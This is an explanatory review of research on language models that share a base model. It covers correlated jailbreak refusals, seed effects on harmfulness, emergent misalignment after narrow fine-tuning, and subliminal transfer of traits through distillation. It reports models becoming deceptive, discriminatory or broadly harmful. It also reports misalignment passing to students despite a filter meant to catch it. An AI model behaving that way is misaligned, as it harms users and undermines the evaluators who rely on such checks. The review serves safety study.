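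They then collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and another model judged which answers were refusals. This gave each model a list of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt. Two models' lists correlate strongly if the prompts that one model refuses least often are also the ones that the other refuses least often.

With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would have slightly different lists. Chang and colleagues remove this noise with a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

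corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

The reliability ρ of a model's list is the correlation it would have with a second list made from 20 fresh answers per prompt. To estimate it, they correlate the rates from the model's odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered answers. Each half has only 10 answers per prompt, so they use the formula 2r/(1 + r) to convert the resulting correlation, r, to the reliability for 20 answers. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.90, the reliability is 1.80/1.90, or about 0.95. If two models have this reliability and their lists correlate at 0.80, the corrected correlation is about 0.84.

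| Pair of models | What they share | Corrected correlation | Variation missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | Base model and post-training data | 0.984 | 3% |
| Two pretraining runs of one recipe | Pretraining data and post-training data | 0.811 | 34% |
| Two recipes | Post-training data | 0.779 | 39% |

The last column, one minus the square of the correlation, is the share of the variation across prompts in one model that a straight-line prediction from the other would miss. The order of the three kinds of pair was the same in all 25 recipes. In smaller models, with 150 and 300 million weights, siblings also agreed much more closely than separate runs did.

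The pretraining data had little effect on which prompts a model failed to refuse. A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation between two models' failures by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032.

Even models from different recipes correlate at 0.779, partly because some prompts are easy or hard for every model to refuse. On one subset of prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate how much of each rate came from the underlying request and how much from the text wrapped around it. Removing both effects widened the gap between siblings and separate runs of one recipe from 0.210 to 0.525. The agreement between siblings therefore goes well beyond what the general difficulty of the prompts explains.

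Errors by the judging model could have inflated these figures, because it might misread similar answers from two siblings in the same way. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. Correlations were higher between siblings than between separate runs by 0.156 using the researchers' labels, and by 0.203 using the judge's labels on the same answers. With so few answers, the true difference between siblings and separate runs could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.29.

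#### Repeating a pretraining run

Chang and colleagues also asked whether siblings agree because of their base model's seed or because of the trained network. They pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and the same order of text. Computers don't reproduce such a long calculation exactly, and small differences in rounding can grow during training.

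After post-training, models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average. With the same recipe, siblings correlated at 0.985 and models from different seeds at 0.814. Repeating the seed raised the correlation only slightly. Sharing just the starting weights, or just the order of the text, made no detectable difference.

Loss barriers follow a similar pattern, since most of Frankle's networks could be connected without a barrier only after a shared period of training. Chang and colleagues did not measure barriers, so we don't know whether the two effects have the same cause.

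#### Which prompts and how many

A correlation doesn't show whether one model fails to refuse more often than another. If one model fails to refuse three prompts 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and another fails to refuse them 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the correlation between their rates is exactly 1.

The pretraining data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance across models in how often they failed to refuse, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the order of the post-training data for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval for the recipe of 12% to 70%. Still, pretraining data seems to affect how often a model fails to refuse more than it affects which prompts succeed.

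An evaluator who predicted one sibling's behaviour from tests of the other would also be wrong about some individual prompts. Of the prompts that a model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time, its sibling reached the same threshold on 75.0%, and a model from another run of the same recipe did so on 60.9%.

#### The same lessons in a different order

These results don't show that siblings keep similar values after different fine-tuning. The siblings were post-trained on the same data, including the same refusal data, and only the order differed. Sharing a base model made them more alike under those conditions, but it might have made much less difference if one sibling had been trained to be cautious and the other to be permissive.

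Chang and colleagues found that a model's list of rates identified its sibling every time among models from all 75 base models, but they note that they tested this only across a new order of the same data, "not across a different fine-tune".

In a partial repeat of the experiment with other safety data, the gap between siblings and separate runs was 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same base models with the original data. This shows that the gap doesn't depend on one safety dataset. But both siblings in each pair were trained on the new data, so the result doesn't show how alike siblings would be if each were trained on a different dataset.

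### Seeds and harmfulness

Siblings that differ only in their seed can still comply with harmful requests at noticeably different rates. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, without safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset and tested the models after each of five epochs. The harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils.

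In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. The seed may not explain all of this difference, because Fraser and colleagues give the example while discussing tests in which the models chose their words partly at random, so even a single model's score would vary from one test to the next. With 440 requests, the standard deviation of a score from that randomness is at most about 2 percentage points. Randomness of that size would usually produce a range of less than 9 points among five models, but this was the widest range in the experiment.

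Fraser's result is compatible with the correlation of 0.984 because it concerns the overall rate, which also varied between Chang's siblings. The training data may also matter. Chang's models all learned to refuse from the same examples, while Fraser's data had nothing to do with refusal, so the loss of safety was a side effect that chance could influence more. The BERT fine-tunes that generalised differently had also learned from data that did not determine the tested behaviour.

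The content of the answers affected harmfulness more than the seed did. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on the same questions, but with answers Llama had written itself. These models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions they were slightly safer than before fine-tuning.

### Differences that appear only after more training

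Two models can pass the same tests and still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches from a partly pretrained OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens (words or word fragments), about 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on. One branch was trained on general web text, one on safety text with harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers, and the other four on text from other sources.

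All six models then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, their scores for refusal, ability and instruction following were within about one percentage point of one another. Lu and colleagues then gave all six the same further training, which did not target safety, and measured how much less often they refused harmful requests.

| Further training | Refusal lost, web branch | Refusal lost, safety branch |
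|---|---|---|
| DPO on general preferences | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning on arithmetic | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |

In the arithmetic experiment, both branches learned to find greatest common divisors about equally well, so learning less does not explain why the safety branch kept more of its refusals.

DPO reduced refusal less when the safety text came last in training. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, DPO lowered refusal by about 21 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by about 36 points in the branch trained on it first.

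The effect also faded as the extra text's share of pretraining shrank. Under DPO, the safety branch's advantage fell from 9.1 points at a 1% share to 3.0 at 0.1% (where it varied widely between seeds) and about 0.5 at 0.01%. Small differences at the end of a very long pretraining run may therefore not matter much. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, so it was not better at recognising harm in general.

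These branches were fine-tuned from slightly different base models, so they are not quite siblings. But they show that equal scores at one stage don't establish equal dispositions. One branch's refusals were easier to remove, and tests before the further training did not detect this.

### Swapping the instruction data

Researchers have to vary both the base model and the fine-tuning data to separate their influences. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) does this for cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. In anchoring, for example, an arbitrary number in a question pulls the answer towards it. The paper compares a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to trigger the bias. A score of 1 means the strongest possible bias in the expected direction, 0 means none, and −1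 the strongest in the opposite direction.

One study fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Three seeds per combination gave 12 models. The study measured 32 biases in each model and tested whether the models' bias scores grouped better by base model or by dataset.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
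|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The silhouette score compares how close each model is to its own group and to the other group. It is near 1 when the groups are clearly separate and near 0 when they overlap heavily. Grouping by base model gave the higher score, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. But that score, 0.104, is still low. Two models with the same base were on average only about 11% closer than two with different bases, so siblings still differed a lot.

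The direction of some biases was more stable. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero, while the official instruction-tuned version of OLMo scored −0.32 and that of T5 scored 0.50. After the datasets were exchanged, most models' scores still had the same sign as that of the official version built on the same base model. So fine-tuning brought out the bias, but the base model largely determined its direction.

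Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping in publicly available fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They could not determine which property of the base model matters, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining data. Chang's results suggest that the particular pretraining run may also matter. Neither instruction dataset was designed to change these biases, so the experiment does not show what happens when fine-tuning targets the measured trait.

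### Training siblings to give different opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained siblings directly on different political opinions. They took 200 survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently, split them into two sets, and trained only on reworded versions of one set. They made eleven training datasets with the same questions but different shares of Democratic answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

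For each fine-tuned model, they counted the answers that matched the Democratic majority (n_D) and the Republican majority (n_R):

agreement = n_D / (n_D + n_R)

Eleven supervised fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 on this measure, so sharing a base model did not keep their expressed values close. The training had covered the meaning of these questions, however, and the scores alone show only that the models learned the opinions they were taught. On questions outside the training data, agreement shifted in the same direction, but by less.

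When the models answered directly, training often exaggerated the balance of opinions in the data. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers might have an agreement of 0.90 rather than 0.70. When the models reasoned before answering, agreement stayed much closer to the share in the training data. Liu and colleagues also compared three base models and training methods applied in several orders, and found that the training methods affected the exaggeration more than the base model did.

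Opinions learned in earlier fine-tuning could also persist through later training. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced dataset brought every Llama model close to neutral, whatever its previous opinions, but DPO on balanced data changed the models' opinions little. Two siblings can therefore finish with the same balanced DPO training and still express different opinions because of their earlier fine-tuning.

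### Emergent misalignment

A model trained on one party's survey answers is expected to give more of them. Emergent misalignment is more surprising, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. Their dataset, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), paired 6,000 requests for help with Python programming with answers that contained security weaknesses. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to get money quickly and arguing for eradicating humanity.

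*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reproduces the effect and extends it to incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

To show that bad answers in the training data cause the misalignment, researchers need siblings that differ only in those answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls with the same base model, prompts, settings and seed, but with good answers. The controls became almost no more misaligned than the original models. Narrow training can therefore make closely matched siblings differ in their broader behaviour.

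#### Shared attention heads

Siblings fine-tuned on different harmful data may still change in the same places. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then looked for the attention heads (components that carry information between words) that contributed most to misalignment.

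Researchers inserted the output of one attention head at a time from a misaligned model into the original model, and measured how far this moved the original model's internal state in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three of the 368 heads were among the five with the largest effect in all three fine-tunes.

Haseeb and Tahir then generated answers from each misaligned model while replacing the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table shows the share of answers that were coherent and clearly misaligned.

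| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. In a test that compared the probabilities of fixed good and bad answers, the outputs of a sibling's heads restored, on average, 59% to 119% of the effect of the model's own heads.

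The shared base model thus seems to let different kinds of bad training cause misalignment through the same mechanism. It does not keep the siblings aligned, since the original model has the same heads and did not need replacing. The evidence is limited because the final experiments used only nine prompts and one seed per fine-tune. Haseeb and Tahir also found the heads using example answers written by the medical fine-tune, so the search may have favoured features specific to those answers.

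#### Predicting which questions go wrong

A model with emergent misalignment may answer one question harmfully and another well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a model's internal response to each question before narrow fine-tuning predicts its score on that question afterwards. Their regressions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, using internal states from either the pretrained model or its instruction-tuned version.

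The regression needed the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions to predict its scores on the rest, so it could not make these predictions before fine-tuning. An evaluator would still need to test the new model, although perhaps on fewer questions.

The pretrained model's own scores predicted the fine-tuned models' scores less well. The correlation averaged about 0.3, which corresponds to only 9% of the variation. The training data mattered too, because fine-tunes of the same model on different narrow datasets had different scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that these scores would be nearly identical on every question if the starting model determined everything.

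Changing only the learning-rate schedule made less difference. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules. Among models that had learned the training examples equally well, no schedule produced a meaningfully better-aligned one.

#### The same rate, different behaviour

Most studies of emergent misalignment summarise a model by the share of its answers to a few general questions that a judge considers misaligned. Domingues and colleagues compared this rate with changes in eight separate behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and abusive content. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

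change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If deception rose from 20% to 60% of answers, the change would be 0.40/0.80, or 0.50.

Among their 104 fine-tunes, 1,317 pairs had identical misalignment rates on the usual eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' changes in at least one of the separate behaviours differed by more than 0.20. Most of the largest differences were in deception. Two models with the same overall rate can therefore have become worse in different ways. The pairs come from all eight base models, and only 624 of the 5,356 possible pairs are siblings, so the 68% is not specific to siblings.

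Behaviour can also change even when the rate is low. Across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average rate of zero on the usual questions, but discrimination increased by 0.18.

The effect of bad data on a fine-tune's behaviour varied with the base model. The average change across datasets and behaviours ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Both extremes need caution, because Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture that LoRA changed only in part, and Ministral-3-14B also lost general ability, which may have made some of its answers look misaligned. Domingues and colleagues used a single seed throughout, so they could not measure how much of the variation was due to chance.

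### What each comparison held fixed

These studies seem to disagree about whether the base model or fine-tuning matters more. Much of the disagreement comes from their designs, because a factor that is the same in every model in a study cannot explain differences between those models.

| Comparison | The same | Different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, siblings | Base model and post-training data | Order of the data | Nearly the same pattern of refusals |
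| Fraser and colleagues | Base model and fine-tuning data | Seed | Harmfulness from 0.73 to 0.82 at the extreme |
| Lu and colleagues | Most of pretraining, all later training | Last part of pretraining | Similar refusal at first, different losses later |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Either the base model or the instruction data | The other one, and the seed | Biases follow the base model more closely |
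| Liu and colleagues | Base model and survey questions | Opinions in the answers | Agreement from 0.00 to 0.99 |
| Domingues and colleagues, controls | Base model, prompts and seed | Good or bad answers | Only bad answers cause broad misalignment |

Shares of variance depend on the study's design in the same way. Suppose differences between base models produce a variance of 4 in some score, and differences between seeds produce a variance of 1. The base model then accounts for 80% of the total. If researchers also vary the fine-tuning data enough to add a variance of 95, the base model accounts for only 4%, although its effect has not changed. Chang's figures of 49%, 32% and 19% therefore describe models with the same post-training data, and would probably be very different if some of that data had taught the models to comply with harmful requests.

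To first order, fine-tuning changes a disposition only if the weight update overlaps with that disposition's gradient, which may explain these findings. Updates from general instruction data may overlap only slightly with the gradients for cognitive biases, in which case siblings keep much of what they inherited. Updates from training on political answers overlap strongly with the gradients for political opinions. In emergent misalignment, an update from training on bad advice about one subject also overlaps with the gradients for harmful behaviour on others. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a disposition is unchanged just because the fine-tuning data contains nothing about it.

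No experiment here varies all the relevant factors at once. Chang and colleagues have many pretraining runs but only one set of post-training data in their main comparison. Domingues and colleagues have 13 fine-tuning datasets, but only one seed and no two pretraining runs of the same recipe. Researchers could combine the designs to measure how much siblings still have in common after learning different values. For example, they could fine-tune several pretraining runs of one recipe on both safe and harmful answers, with several seeds for each, and then compare the models' refusals, opinions and other behaviour.

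## Traits passed from one model to another by distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to pass on a skill. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can also acquire a trait of the teacher's from data with no evident connection to that trait. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, is strongest when teacher and student come from the same base model, as siblings do.

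### A preference carried by numbers

Most later experiments follow the original procedure, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. Researchers instruct a model to love cats and think about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
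4. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student, in many different wordings, what its favourite animal is.

A control student is trained in the same way, but on numbers that the original model wrote without the instruction. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* and collected 2,000 answers from each model. The original model named cats in 3.1% of its answers, the control student in 2.9%, and the student of the cat-loving teacher in 91.1%. Fine-tuning on numbers therefore does not create the preference by itself.

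Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour, and they used code and written-out reasoning as well as numbers. Some of their teachers had acquired the trait through fine-tuning rather than from an instruction. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but, according to Nief and colleagues, for only four animals in Qwen (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix). They found no transfer between models that had started pretraining from different random weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, add that a language-model judge could not identify the trait from the data.

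The new preference can depend heavily on the prompt. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud..."). Without that prompt, it named wolves in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. So a student may have acquired a habit tied to one context rather than a general disposition.

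### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also built a much smaller example, an image classifier with ten outputs for the ten handwritten digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trains only on the digits. The student starts from the same random weights and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, so it never sees a digit or a label. In the version by Li, Ying and colleagues, the student classified 75.2% of real digits correctly. A student that started from different random weights scored 9.5%, which is about chance.

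Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that covers this case. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step that lowers its loss on some trait. If the student then takes a small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, that step also lowers the student's loss on the trait, or leaves it unchanged to first order. This holds even if the inputs on which the student imitates the teacher are unrelated to the trait.

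The derivation below follows the account by Zhang and Chen (2026) in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the teacher's change to them. Let z(θ) be the list of all the outputs that the student will imitate, and let J be the table of rates at which each of these outputs responds to each weight at θ₀. For a small Δ, the first-order formula gives the change in the teacher's outputs:

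z(θ₀ + Δ) − z(θ₀) ≈ JΔ

The student, still at θ₀, trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. The gradient of this loss is −JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. A gradient step of size η therefore changes the student's weights by

δ = ηJᵀJΔ

The dot product of the student's change with the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student cannot move against the teacher's direction, and it moves partly along it if the teacher's change affected any imitated output.

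For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and Δ = (0.3, 0.1). The teacher's output changes by 0.5. With η = 0.1, the student's weights move by (0.05, 0.10), at an angle of 45 degrees to the teacher's weight change Δ. The two weight changes have a positive dot product of 0.025, even though the student moved the second weight further than the first and the teacher did the opposite.

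The trait enters through the way the teacher changed. If the teacher took a gradient step on the trait's loss L, then Δ = −ε∇L(θ₀) for some small ε. The student's step changes its own loss on the trait by about

∇L(θ₀) · δ = −(η/ε)‖JΔ‖²

which is zero or negative.

This argument fails if the student starts from different weights. The student's outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait, and its weights affect its outputs through a different table of rates. The dot product is no longer a squared length, so it can have either sign. But the theorem shows only that a shared start is sufficient under its assumptions, not that transfer is impossible without one.

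#### Many steps instead of one

The theorem does not cover the later steps of training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed 100 runs of the digit experiment with three extra outputs. On average, the gradients for imitating the teacher and for classifying digits were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.0075. But their dot product was positive on 78% of the steps, and the small gains added up to an average accuracy of 55.3%. This slight alignment causes the transfer in this small network. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

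In similar experiments, Zhang and Chen found that transfer first rose as the teacher moved further from the shared start, because its outputs then carried a clearer signal. Beyond a certain distance, transfer fell, probably because the first-order formula was no longer accurate.

Starting from the same weights is not enough to pass on a trait that hardly shows in the imitated outputs, because JΔ is then small. Zhang and Chen trained classifiers on both digits and clothing, then trained each teacher further to confuse trousers with sandals. The students started from the classifiers' weights before this further training and imitated only the digit outputs, on images of digits. A narrow, fully connected student made the clothing error 41% as often as its teacher. In convolutional networks, which combine local patterns in an image, almost none of the error carried over.

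The theorem also explains less about instructed teachers. An instruction changes the model's outputs without changing its weights, so there is no Δ for the student to move along. The number experiments with instructed teachers therefore need a further explanation.

### Are shared weights necessary?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested transfer between models, mainly versions of Pythia-160M, that share only part of their history. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, and had it write number sequences. They trained students from various base models on the filtered numbers and measured the probability that each student gave to the teacher's animal on 50 new sentences.

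Tang and colleagues pretrained two new models because the models in the public Pythia collection that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to have the same ones. They also tested OLMo models with 1 billion weights from the DataDecide collection, and pairs of models that differed in size or architecture.

The table shows how many runs beat every control student and, for those runs, the gain over the matched control. "Starting weights" are the random weights before pretraining, so only the same-model rows describe fine-tunes of one base model.

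| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
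| OLMo, same starting weights, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same pretraining text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia with 160 million and 410 million weights | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

By chance, more than about 2% to 6% of the runs in a row would rarely have scored above every control. Every row exceeded that share, so transfer occurred in all of them and does not require a shared base model. But sharing a base model makes a large difference. When two Pythia models shared neither starting weights nor data order, four in five runs showed no clear transfer, and half of the rest gained less than one point.

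Sharing only the random starting weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo, where such pairs did no better than pairs that shared neither weights nor text. The OLMo result matches what Chang and colleagues found for refusals.

The figures come from a wide search over training settings, so they don't show how often transfer would happen in ordinary practice. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. The OLMo students lost almost none of this ability. The traits were simple preferences, mostly for animals, and the models were small.

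#### When identical models transmit little

Tang and colleagues also ran the experiment on versions of Pythia saved during pretraining. When teacher and student both started from the same early version, the student picked up the teacher's preference only weakly, even though the teacher had learned it almost perfectly. Transfer rose sharply with versions saved later in pretraining.

A model's ability to transmit a preference developed separately from its ability to acquire one. For example, the version of Pythia-160M saved after 85,000 steps was a better teacher than student. A formula that multiplied one number for the teacher by one for the student, with a correction for how close the two versions were, accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in transmission between pairs of Pythia versions. How much of a trait is transmitted thus depends on the properties of each model as well as on what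 they share.

#### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

In a second set of experiments, the students wrote continuations of ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, instead of from numbers. The preference again passed between different models, but same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Among 30 pairs of different models, the preference passed in 26, and in 13 the student acquired more of it than it did from a teacher with its own base model.

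This is weaker evidence of a hidden channel, because the teacher's probabilities can reveal the animal even when the text does not mention it. A teacher trained to prefer bears put bear-related words among its ten most likely next words over a hundred times as often as the original model did. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the training loss, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-weight Pythia model to the 410-million-weight one, though some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

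### What carries the trait

If a student model can pick up a love of cats from arbitrary numbers, its teacher must choose those numbers slightly differently from an ordinary model. The teacher may simply use some numbers more often. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. They then built artificial sequences by drawing every number independently with those frequencies, which removed any dependence on the prompt or on earlier numbers. Across four traits and three Pythia models, these sequences produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the teacher's own sequences.

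The frequencies explain less of the transfer in other models. In OLMo, the artificial sequences produced only 5% to 36% as much transfer. In earlier experiments on larger, instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen, shuffling the numbers across all the teacher's answers nearly eliminated the effect, although it left the overall frequencies unchanged. Much of the signal in those models must therefore depend on the order of the numbers or their match with the prompt.

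Neither result explains why a preference for cats should make a model favour particular numbers. The connection might come from meaning, as in the saying that cats have nine lives, or it might be an accident of how the network stores information. Hadley and Gultepe tried to tell these apart by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should blur meaningful associations but create new accidental ones, which the teacher and student share. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and 1.3 times as strong in Llama-3.1-8B.

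This is good evidence that accidental structure can carry a trait if both models share it. The experiment measured the effect of structure the researchers had added, so it is less clear how much of the transfer in an ordinary model works this way. Hadley and Gultepe also conclude that teacher and student must start from the same weights, but the transfer between Pythia and OLMo contradicts this. Models trained on similar text may develop some of the same connections.

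#### Steering vectors

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal state in roughly one direction. Researchers can add such a direction, called a steering vector, to a model's internal state while it runs to push its behaviour towards a trait. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's internal state in a similar direction. This would explain how a teacher that was only instructed to have a trait can pass it on, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

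They tested the explanation by removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and the students acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed over half of the trait. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the traits that passed most strongly tended to be those that the teacher's vector could induce directly (correlation 0.75). *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) reports that when researchers steer the teacher away from a trait, the student's internal state generally shifts away from it too.

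Hadley and Gultepe's results only partly fit this. Their students reproduced the vector when the teacher had been steered with one, but not when the teacher had been given an instruction. The studies may disagree because they derived their vectors differently. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the instruction causes while the model writes numbers. In Pythia, Tang and colleagues could no longer detect a link between steering and transfer once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

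Number frequencies describe the data and steering vectors describe the models, so the two accounts don't really compete. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared measures based on each. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B teachers to prefer one of 30 colours, cities, animals or trees, and recorded how much the student's preference for each of the 30 increased. One measure compared how two traits changed the probabilities of the numbers or other items the teacher wrote. Its correlation with the pattern of transfer ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 across twelve experiments. The other measure, the effect of steering the original model with the teacher's vector, had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 and was higher in all twelve.

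#### Disputed training conditions

Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as a side effect of LoRA. In their experiments, it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training, and only with optimisers that scale the step for each weight separately. But Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, at a much higher learning rate. So neither low-rank training nor such an optimiser is necessary in general, although both may make transfer much easier in the larger models that Nief, Blank and their colleagues used.

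Failed transfer is also hard to interpret, because the teacher's data can contain information about a trait that the student doesn't acquire. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that made the original model best predict the teacher's numbers. For Qwen, the instruction they recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The method also worked on data from teachers whose students had not acquired the trait. Small changes to the students' training, such as adding meaningless text to their standing instruction, then made some of these students acquire it.

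### Acquiring a trait and already having it

Subliminal learning shows how easily one model can acquire another's trait, but the student lacks the trait before training, so this is not evidence that siblings already share it. In the cat experiment, the teacher and the original model had identical weights and differed only in the instruction, yet the teacher named cats in about 90% of its answers and the original model in 3%. When the teacher has acquired the trait by fine-tuning, the two models start out close in weights but with different preferences. Chang and colleagues' correlated refusals are better evidence of what siblings have in common, because neither model learned from the other.

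The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong always used the same base model for teacher and student, yet in 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Students mostly moved towards related traits, so with a shared base model, the general direction of a preference transferred better than the exact preference.

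The same mechanism can make siblings more alike if a developer trains one on the other's outputs. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes teachers that became misaligned through narrow fine-tuning and students that started from the same aligned model. The students trained on the teachers' answers to harmless prompts, after a separate model had filtered out any answers that still looked misaligned. The students became misaligned anyway, though less than when they learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Misalignment also passed to students that wrote the training text themselves and received only the teacher's guidance on it.
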